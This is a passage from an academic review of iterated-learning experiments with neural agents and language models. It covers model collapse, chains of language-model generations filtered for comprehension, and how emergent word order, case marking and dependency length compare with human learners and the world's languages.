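Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Training on the real text lowered it from 115 to 34. They then had each model continue every block of the text and trained the next model on the continuations, which raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. The later models mostly wrote text to which the first model assigned very high probability, plus some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the real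 data in every generation, performance degraded only slightly.

The continuations came from beam search, which looks for the most probable text. This is close to the greedy choice that would have eliminated free order in the path chains after one generation, so beam search probably caused some of the loss of variety.

The children in this experiment also saw little or no data from before their parent. Rylan Schaeffer reran the simulations behind the theory, adding each generation's data to the old data, and collapse did not occur. In May 2026, physicists showed that for some simple statistical models even one real data point from outside the loop is enough to prevent collapse, according to Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'*. This is good news for companies training models, but a child that can always consult the original language is no longer in a strict chain,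 which changes the question for linguists.

Keeping old data does not stop every kind of drift. In *Bias Amplification* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2's sentence completions leaned further to the political right over the generations, even when they used measures that limited collapse. They traced collapse and bias to different sets of neurons. Training on generated data need not be harmful, however. In the mathematical model of *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026), chains can settle on a structured data set and stay there.

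### Ten generations and three filters

*AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*, a one-page letter to *Nature* by Smith, Kirby, Guo and Griffiths in September 2024, made the link between model collapse and human language. According to a later paper, its argument is that human languages have to be both easy to learn and expressive, and that a model training on its own output has no pressure to stay expressive.

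That later paper, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (May 2026), is the largest test of the idea so far. The researchers used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about seven billion weights each. In every generation, the previous model writes 50,000 continuations of short prompts, a filter discards some of them, and the researchers fine-tune the *original* base model on the rest. Because each generation starts from the same base model, only the text passes down the chain, as in the path experiments. They ran ten generations with five seeds per condition.

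One filter keeps every passage, another keeps a random 70%, and the third keeps the best 70% as scored by a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B. The scoring uses three tasks, which are answering questions from the passage, checking that its statements are consistent, and summarising it faithfully.

The main score is a version of topographic similarity that compares the meanings of sentences with their grammatical structure. Human-written text scores 0.43. For LLaMA-2 the results were:

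| Generation | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% by comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Accuracy on a separate test of whether the model can interpret new combinations of familiar words also rose and then fell without a filter, from 34% to 39% and then to 21%. With the comprehension filter, it ended at 41%. Mistral's scores were nearly the same.

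The random filter, the important control, discards as much text as the comprehension filter but brings no benefit, so the comprehension filter's benefit comes from which passages it keeps. This agrees with Kirby and colleagues' finding that learning alone does not keep a language expressive. It also supports the previous section's suggestion that parents in a path chain should teach only the utterances a listener can interpret.

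Unlike the path agents, these models regularised a great deal. Among 200 English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% without a filter and to 71% with the comprehension filter. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by generation 3, while "went" still appeared at generation 10 in 94% of the places that call for it. This fits the theory of the learning bottleneck, which predicts that rare irregular words disappear first.

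Some of this probably comes from the sampling settings. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which builds in the over-matching described earlier (with an exponent of 1.25), and also cut off the least likely words. A low temperature doesn't limit how much the child reads, although they call temperature a bottleneck. At a temperature of 1.0, the regular share reached 81%, so the lower temperature is only part of the explanation.

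### How far to trust the filter result

The comprehension filter only loosely approximates being understood. In the path chains, a listener has to recover the meaning that the speaker started from. Here the speaker continues a prompt, so there is no intended meaning to recover, and the scoring model gives higher scores to passages that are clear and coherent in general. A filter that kept the most fluent 70% without testing comprehension might have done as well. The researchers got 0.47 at generation 10 with a scorer from a different model family, so a quirk of one scorer is unlikely to explain the result, but selection for fluency still could.

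The scorer also never learns from the chain. It always gives higher scores to passages that work as ordinary English, which keeps the chain close to a fixed language. A real listener grows up with their community's language and can adapt when it changes.

The comprehension scores in the table peak at generation 5 and then fall from 0.51 to 0.48. The mixed path language seemed to work for about five generations before it became unintelligible, so "sustains" is a strong word for a chain that stopped at generation 10. The paper's estimates of when the unfiltered chain would settle range from generation 17 to 30.

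The paper relies too heavily on one control. The scores might rise early only because the first generations clean up messy human text. To rule this out, the researchers started another chain from an artificial, perfectly regular corpus, and the score still rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. With five seeds, a rise of 0.02 is weak evidence. If the published effect size for the main peak compares it with the starting score, seeds typically differed by about 0.03, which is more than the rise itself. Also, no model in the published algorithm ever trains on the starting corpus, so the corpus could influence the chain only through the prompts. The first thing to check in the public code is whether it works this way too.

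The models date from 2023 and are small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models may have stronger or different priors.

The citations are careless in places. The paper twice misattributes the *Nature* letter to Shumailov and colleagues and omits it from the references. Kenny Smith's publication list at the University of Edinburgh gives the correct authors. The paper also cites Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith as evidence that learners trained by gradient descent behave like Bayesian ones in a chain, but the participants in that study were people. These errors don't change the scores, but they weaken the case for applying the theory to neural networks.

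### Passing things on by prompt

Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had language models learn artificial languages from examples in the prompt, then use those languages to identify objects for each other. The languages started without structure but gained some with use, and two models could communicate successfully. Passing the languages down through generations made them easier to learn, but sometimes left a degenerate vocabulary, with too few words to tell the objects apart.

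*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* attributes this to too little pressure to compress in one place and to compression without communication in another, and the two explanations are incompatible. But the models were playing a communication game. If a vocabulary can degenerate even then, having a listener isn't enough to prevent it, and the deciding factor may be whether failures of understanding affect what the next generation learns. Stengel-Eskin, Kirby and colleagues (2026) have since studied languages that arise when several models interact in more complex settings.

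A chain can also pass on knowledge. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, such as a machine whose dials must match the state of its lamps. Eight agents played one life each, in turn, and each inherited only a 300-character note from the one before. For comparison, a single agent played all eight lives and remembered everything. All six models tested did worse in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience.

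Liu then separated the causes. These are the average scores of one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten worlds where it lost most, out of five points:

| What the next agent receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because one agent plays every life | 4.24 |

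Most of the loss comes from summarising a summary. A rule stated correctly in one note was also correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing rule was added only 14% of the time. Those two rates alone would make the share of rules in the notes level off at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 56%, close to the 50% at which Liu's notes stopped improving.

The chains in this study never broke down, and on average they were still improving in the last life. The rules exist outside the chain, as in the model of Prystawski and colleagues, so each agent can rediscover what is missing from the note.

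### Which failures come back

| Study | Learner | What changes between generations |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | OPT-125m | Weights |
| *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* | LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B | Weights, always starting from the same base model |
| Ring, word order | GPT-2 | Unclear |
| Ring, word order | Small networks trained from scratch | Weights |
| Ren and colleagues (2024) | Four chat models | Prompt only |
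| Kouwenhoven and colleagues | Language models | Prompt only |
| Liu | Six models, including GPT-6 Astra | Prompt only |

Two failures of the small networks clearly recur in pretrained language models. Vocabularies can degenerate until one form covers many meanings, as "first right 1" did for thousands of paths, and faulty output can enter the next generation's training data and accumulate. Variation also narrows, more strongly than in the path chains, and the learner's earlier training can set the direction.

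A path agent can't learn a word that never appears in its input, whereas each generation in the LLaMA and Mistral chains started from a base model whose training data contained "wrung" many times. When a rare form vanishes from such a chain, the child model can usually still produce it but no longer does, so a few examples might bring it back.

None of these chains starts with redundant coding, drops markers at random or selects the shortest of several utterances, so the two breakdowns that Lian and colleagues found remain untested in pretrained models. Selection would work the same way, but the repair rate might differ. A pretrained model may well fix a truncated English sentence because it knows what a complete one looks like, but that knowledge would help much less in an invented language. A researcher could run the same chain in English and in an invented language, with fixed order and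 markers at the start, ℓ = 3 at each hand-over and a fresh listener at every generation. Half of the chains should use a word order that English doesn't, because a chain that keeps English order may do so only because the model was pretrained on English.

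## Comparing the results with people and with the world's languages

A simulated language can look human for reasons that have nothing to do with people, as when models pretrained on English keep English word order. A resemblance means more if people show the same pattern under the same conditions and for a comparable reason. The reason is the hardest of these to check. Zhang and colleagues warn that a network may show a human pattern because its training found an easy solution, without having anything that corresponds to human memory limits. They copy the design of an experiment with people as closely as possible and then change one property of the agents at a time.

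"Human" results can also come from either laboratory participants or real languages. The participants, usually adults who already speak another language, learn a tiny language for a few days, while real languages develop over centuries of use by children and adults. The records of real languages are uneven. Kuribayashi and colleagues used the largest public database for *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (2024), but they acknowledge that their estimates of how common each word order is may underweight minority languages.

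### Word order and markers

The chains that kept both fixed order and markers ended in a state that many real languages share. But these chains differed from people in the laboratory, who began to drop redundant markers within three days.

Agents that communicate behave more like people. In a 2023 study by Lian and colleagues, agents dropped markers more often when word order was fixed than when it was flexible, as people do. But to deal with the ambiguity of the flexible language, the agents tended to settle on one order and use fewer markers, while most people kept both orders and used the markers more systematically. Both outcomes have parallels in the world's languages, since English developed in the first way and Russian resembles the second.

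The conditions match less well. The participants learned without a partner, and Fedzechkina, Newport and Jaeger conclude in *Balancing Effort and Information Transmission During Language Acquisition* (2017) that the biases behind such patterns operate during learning. The agents changed almost nothing while they learned, and the notable changes came in a communication phase that the participants never had. Lian and colleagues suggest that the listener network can also represent the speaker's own prediction, made before speaking, of whether a message will be understood. This is plausible, but it makes the simulation hard to refute, because the same phase can represent conversation when people need a partner and private monitoring when they don't.

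A result from Zhang and colleagues raises a more serious doubt about the reason. They taught agents a verb-first language in which the subject came before the object half the time and after it the other half. Every noun had one form as a subject and another as an object, so a listener never needed word order to know who did what. During communication, each of the 20 pairs fixed the order anyway, some always putting the subject first and the others always putting the object first. The language ended with redundant coding, because both the noun forms and the word order showed who did what.

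In the 2023 experiment, settling on one word order looked like a way to resolve ambiguity. Here the agents settled on one order even though there was no ambiguity, so this probably has little to do with what the listener needs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may not regularise word order strongly when case marking is available. The agents may therefore show the trade-off between fixed word order and case marking because they tend to reduce variety in general, and then lose the markers once the order is predictable.

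Levshina points out in *Cross-Linguistic Trade-Offs and Causal Relationships Between Cues to Grammatical Subject and Object* that a proper test of efficiency in real languages would need data on which cues occur together in each sentence and context. Averages over whole languages can't show whether speakers add a marker exactly when word order leaves the meaning unclear. Researchers can check this in simulations because they have every utterance and its intended meaning.

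### Marking only the objects that need it

Some languages mark only certain objects, a pattern linguists call differential case marking. In Spanish, "Pepe sees the film" is *Pepe ve la película*, but "Pepe sees the actress" is *Pepe ve a la actriz*, with an extra *a* before the object. Unlike a film, an actress could be the one doing the seeing. Other languages similarly mark subjects only when they are unusual.

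One of the two main explanations is that speakers save effort by using a marker only where a listener might otherwise misunderstand. The other is that people prefer to pair unusual forms with unusual events, whether or not anybody would be confused. Corpus work by Levshina supports the first explanation over the second.

In 2012, Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport tested this with a miniature language that people learned over four days from videos with spoken descriptions. Compared with the language they had heard, the learners came to use the marker more often on untypical nouns, such as animate objects or inanimate subjects. The researchers concluded that learners restructure a language in ways that make communication more efficient.

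Kenny Smith and Jennifer Culbertson pointed out that the language that marked objects had ten animate nouns, five of which occurred only as subjects and five only as objects. Someone who had learned the nouns could always tell who did what, so the extra markers can't have helped a listener much. In their study, *Communicative pressures shape language during communication (not learning)*, they adapted the experiment for more than 300 people and added a phase in which participants used the language with a simple chatbot. Differential marking appeared when people had to communicate, but learning alone did not reliably produce it.

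Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2025), in *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents*, repeated the test with agents that both speak and listen. In their object-marking languages, ten entities could be subjects or objects and ten others could only be objects. With eight actions, this gives 8 × 10 × (10 + 9) = 1,520 meanings. An untrained network has no information that bakers are alive and cakes are not. It can only learn that some entities never act, so the researchers can separate typical roles from everything people know about animals and things, which no experiment with people can do.

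The first starting language came from Smith and Culbertson. The other two had equally frequent orders and the same rate of marking in both, so that agents could not simply exaggerate a pattern in the input. Lian and colleagues trained 50 pairs on each:

| Starting language | Subject-first sentences | Sentences with the marker | Odds of a marker when roles are ambiguous, compared with when they are clear |
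|---|---|---|---|
| Marks objects, uneven | 60% | 67% of subject-first, 50% of object-first | 1.3 times as high |
| Marks objects, even | 50% | 67% | 1.6 times as high |
| Marks subjects, even | 50% | 67% | 2.0 times as high |

The last column gives the results after communication, with the published regression coefficients (0.25, 0.49 and 0.70) converted into odds on the assumption that they are differences in log odds. If half of the clear sentences had a marker, 56% of the ambiguous ones would have one in the first language and 67% in the last. After learning alone, the agents just reproduced the proportions in their input.

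Differential marking appears under the same condition in the agents as in Smith and Culbertson's participants, and the reason seems at least partly similar. The agents had no preference for pairing odd forms with odd events, so the most likely cause is the listener's difficulty. Of the three patterns in this section, this one is probably the best match in both condition and cause.

The agents' pattern matches people's only loosely. People used more markers overall once they communicated, while the agents used fewer and relied mainly on word order. In the uneven language, the agents' odds of producing a subject-first sentence were about 30 times as high for ambiguous meanings as for clear ones, while their odds of using the marker were 1.3 times as high. People often over-used one order too, but they also added markers to make sure their partner understood. Once agents have nearly fixed the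 order, a marker adds little information for the listener, which may be why the marking effect was weakest in the language that already had a dominant order.

The result also depends on how many sentences have markers in the agents' starting language. In preliminary runs with markers on only half of the sentences, the agents tended to drop them altogether, which left nothing to compare, so Lian and colleagues chose 67%. The agents may therefore have been on course to lose all their markers when the 200 rounds of communication ended, with the useful ones disappearing last. Running the same pairs for longer would show whether the difference is stable, unless their language breaks down first.

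One unexpected similarity is that agents, like the 2012 participants early in learning, tended to use the marker in sentences that put the marked noun first. But the agents were more likely than people to keep accidental patterns. The uneven language had more markers on subject-first sentences, and the agents kept this association through communication, while people lost it as they learned.

### Keeping related words close together

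"I checked it out" is easier to say and understand than "I checked the place you recommended out", where four words separate "checked" from "out". Languages tend to keep words that depend on each other close together, and corpus studies find that these words are closer in real sentences than in random reorderings of those sentences. The tendency is weaker in languages that put the verb last, such as Japanese and Turkish, and in languages with rich case marking. People who learn miniature languages also change them in ways that bring such words closer together, whatever their native language.

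Chaabouni and colleagues looked for the same tendency in their 2019 chains. They let speakers split one phrase of a path and wrap it around another. For the path two left, one right, three up, an agent could say

```
local:  first left first 2 second right second 1 third up third 3
split:  first left second right second 1 first 2 third up third 3
```

Markers come before both the command and the quantity, so the split version is still unambiguous. The phrases, and the two parts within each phrase, could come in any order. To keep the number of utterances manageable, the researchers used only the 972 paths with three segments. Each path has 48 local utterances and 96 split ones.

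A language with 144 ways of saying something is harder to learn than one with 48, even if distance doesn't matter. To keep the number of patterns from affecting the comparison, Chaabouni and colleagues also built control languages that allowed exactly 24 patterns each, with or without splits. The agents learned the local controls faster than the split ones, and the gap was clearer than the one between the full languages. In the chain, the first agent trained on equal numbers of local and split utterances, and later agents increasingly preferred the local ones.

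This was the strongest of the human tendencies in the 2019 study. But the published plot shows only one of five runs, and accuracy in that run falls over four generations, from 99.99% to 87.62%, 84.54% and 79.38%. Some of the drop could come from the scoring problem described earlier, in which a child loses points because its utterance happens to be missing from the parent's sample. Some may be real decay, so the language may have become more local and less reliable at the same time.

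Zhang and colleagues' objection that the paths are already sequences matters most here. To split a phrase, the speaker has to leave a segment half described and come back to it. A network that follows its input in order would avoid this even if it faced no penalty for separating related words.

Their own agents therefore get a meaning as an unordered set of slots, as in NeLLCom. One of the two participants in each scene has a description of three words, such as "by frozen river". Suppose that Tom, who is by the frozen river, chases Jerry. Leaving out the case marking, the agents can say this in two ways in each language:

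| Language | Utterance | Which phrase comes first | Distance from verb to Tom + to Jerry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb first | chase Jerry Tom by frozen river | Short | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Verb first | chase Tom by frozen river Jerry | Long | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Verb last | frozen river by Tom Jerry chase | Long | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Verb last | Jerry frozen river by Tom chase | Short | 1 + 5 = 6 |

An agent that favors short distances should therefore put the short phrase first in one language and the long phrase first in the other. Speakers of English and Japanese tend to differ in this way.

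In the first of three experiments, half of the scenes described the subject and half described the object. Keeping distances as short as possible required a different word order for each kind of scene. The agents settled on one order, and about half of their utterances had short distances, as expected by chance. In the human experiment that Zhang and colleagues followed, people still shortened distances even when doing so conflicted with keeping a regular word order.

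The second experiment, with 40 pairs per condition, removed the conflict by using only one kind of scene, so a single fixed order could keep distances short every time. The agents tended to put the short phrase first, as described earlier. This shortened distances in the verb-first language (in 38 of the 40 pairs) and lengthened them in the verb-last one.

Zhang and colleagues expected noise to favour short distances, because a listener who misses a word can guess it more easily from related words nearby. They hid a random 10% of the words from the listener, and also tried a smaller speaker network as a rough stand-in for limited memory. Neither change reversed the preference in the verb-last language. The published comparisons still hint that noise favours short distances, since the share of short-distance utterances ended about six points higher with noise in *both* languages. A habit of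 putting short phrases first can't explain that, because it would raise the share in one language and lower it in the other. The smaller speaker strengthened the short-first habit in the verb-first language and had no clear effect at the end in the verb-last one.

Only the third experiment gave a consistent preference for short distances. It used the impatient listener of Rita and colleagues, which guesses after every word. In the verb-first language, the final share of short distances was 35 points higher than in the control, and in the verb-last language it was 48 points higher. Adding noise made no further difference.

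A lead of 35 points means that the verb-first control can't have been above 65%, yet the corresponding control in the second experiment reached 89%. The researchers had doubled the size of the networks and cut the learning rate during communication to a tenth, because impatient listeners were hard to train. These settings seem to have weakened the short-first habit before the researchers introduced the impatient listener. The experiment shows that word-by-word listening pushes agents towards short distances in both languages, but it doesn't quite show that this push would overcome a well-established short-first habit.

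The reason for this pattern is less clear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that short distances reduce the listener's temporary uncertainty. Yet the agents put the long phrase first in the verb-last language, where a listener with perfect memory should prefer the short phrase first too, because "Jerry" narrows down ten candidates and "frozen" only three. If all the words of a kind are equally likely, such a listener has on average 6.8 bits left to resolve after each word when "Jerry" comes first, and 7.6 bits when the long phrase does.

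Forgetting may explain this. If a name comes at the start, the network has to keep it in its state for five more words, and the listener is tested on it after each one. Forgetting a name does more harm than forgetting an adjective, so it may help to keep both names near the end. If so, the cause is similar to the one many linguists propose for people, which is also memory. Recording which parts of the meaning the listener gets wrong after each word would test this directly.

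### Why agents and people differ

Chaabouni and colleagues attribute the difference to networks' lack of a human-like pressure to save effort. They argue that researchers should therefore not expect efficient languages from networks, and should build some notion of effort into the agents. This explanation fits the chains well, where a marker takes the speaker almost no effort, but it doesn't fit the later experiments. Agents that communicated used fewer markers than people did, and a stronger preference for saving effort would widen that gap.

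Lian and colleagues think that learners need a reason to be understood, and that more natural conditions of learning and use may matter more than built-in biases. Several groups had proposed this earlier, including Galke, Ram and Raviv in 2022. The strongest support comes from differential marking, because people and agents both showed it only once they communicated. This view explains less well why the 2017 participants changed their language without a partner, and why agents fix the word order when the listener doesn't need it.

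Lian and colleagues also list knowledge and preferences that people have and the agents lack. People know which things are alive, like to mention them first, and may associate longer forms with unusual events. They propose giving agents some of this knowledge by starting them with representations learned from large amounts of text. This could make the results more human-like, but the agents would also pick up patterns from the languages in that text, so a match with people or real languages would be weaker evidence about where a pattern comes from.

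Zhang and colleagues argue that the agents lack a realistic limit on processing. In their experiments, one change to the listener produced the preference in both languages. A smaller network and missing words did not have the same effect, so "processing limits" is too broad a label. The evidence also comes from a single architecture. They used plain recurrent networks in the third experiment because agents with gated units, which are better at keeping information, never learned to communicate reliably with an impatient listener.

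Architecture may matter as much as any of these pressures. Lian writes in the thesis, citing Kuribayashi and colleagues, that different networks have different built-in biases, and lists comparing architectures as future work. Some evidence already suggests that architecture matters. In the verb-first language, plain recurrent agents ended with 89% short distances, while gated agents averaged about as many long distances as short ones. In the 2019 study, speakers with attention learned fastest when the phrases followed the path from start to finish. Without attention, the agents preferred the exact reverse order, probably because the last thing the encoder read was then the first thing the decoder had to produce.

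Human children understand sentences better when the clauses follow the order of events. A researcher who tested only agents with attention could have accurately reported that those speakers share this bias, and one who tested only agents without attention could have accurately reported the opposite. A claim that neural networks in general share a human preference needs evidence from at least two architectures, and preferably a third without recurrent units.

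That third kind is missing from these experiments because Zhang and colleagues did not manage to adapt transformers, the architecture of current language models, to their set-up. They expect that the same mechanism would not lead transformers to put short phrases first, because transformers don't build up a sentence through a single running state, but that an impatient listener could still favour short distances. Earlier findings on pretrained transformers are mixed. In English, these models share human preferences for short distances, but Zhao found no such preference in 2022 when they produced an artificial language based partly on English. Zhao attributes this to transformers' ability to look back at any earlier word, which means that distance adds little difficulty.

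### Does a human-like language lose its redundancy?

Most of these simulations count the loss of a redundant cue as success, which is open to question. Keogh and Lupyan (2024) call redundancy a puzzle because every language has plenty of it, yet speakers tend to shorten or omit whatever is predictable. *How redundant is language really?* (2022) makes a similar point about grammar, where redundant marking is common but there are also trade-offs between word order and case.

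One answer, proposed by Tal and Arnon in *Redundancy can benefit learning* (2022), is that an extra cue can make a language easier to learn even though it makes the system more complicated. In experiments that support this, children learned an unfamiliar construction better when word order and case marking both showed who did what than when only word order did, although they had to learn an extra ending.

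For adults, though, redundant endings may make a language harder to learn. In *Redundancy can hinder adult L2 grammar learning*, 58 English speakers learned a miniature language about aliens that chase, catapult and jump over each other. For 30 of them, every subject ended in *-i* and every object in *-o*. The other 28 heard no such endings and learned more. These results fit Levshina's suggestion that growing numbers of adult learners cause a language to gradually lose its endings, while children pass them on without difficulty.

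It isn't obvious whether a network is more like a child learning a language or an adult in a short laboratory experiment. The path agents hear hundreds of thousands of utterances and train until they stop improving, which is closer to a child's exposure to language than to three days in a laboratory. As listeners, the 2019 agents with attention learned the reverse and arbitrary orders faster with markers. Well-trained learners with plenty of input might be expected to keep redundant coding, so it may be wrong to count its survival in these chains as a failure.

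A chain experiment with people points to the same conclusion. *Imperfect language learning reduces morphological overspecification* began with 15 small languages whose verb endings repeated what the noun had already shown about who was acting. The participants' native language, Russian, has plenty of this kind of agreement, so it gave them no reason to drop the ending. As the title states, imperfect learning reduced the redundancy.

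The neural chains have never had a condition like this, because their stopping rule ensures that nearly every learner learns well. A closer copy of the human design would start with fixed order and markers, stop training some child networks after one or two passes through the data, and let the rest finish. If the markers faded only in chains with unfinished learners, and listeners could still recover the paths, the simulation would match the human results in the pattern and the condition that produces it, and quite possibly in the cause. However, unfinished networks also make random mistakes, so these chains could easily lose their phrases before they lost their markers.
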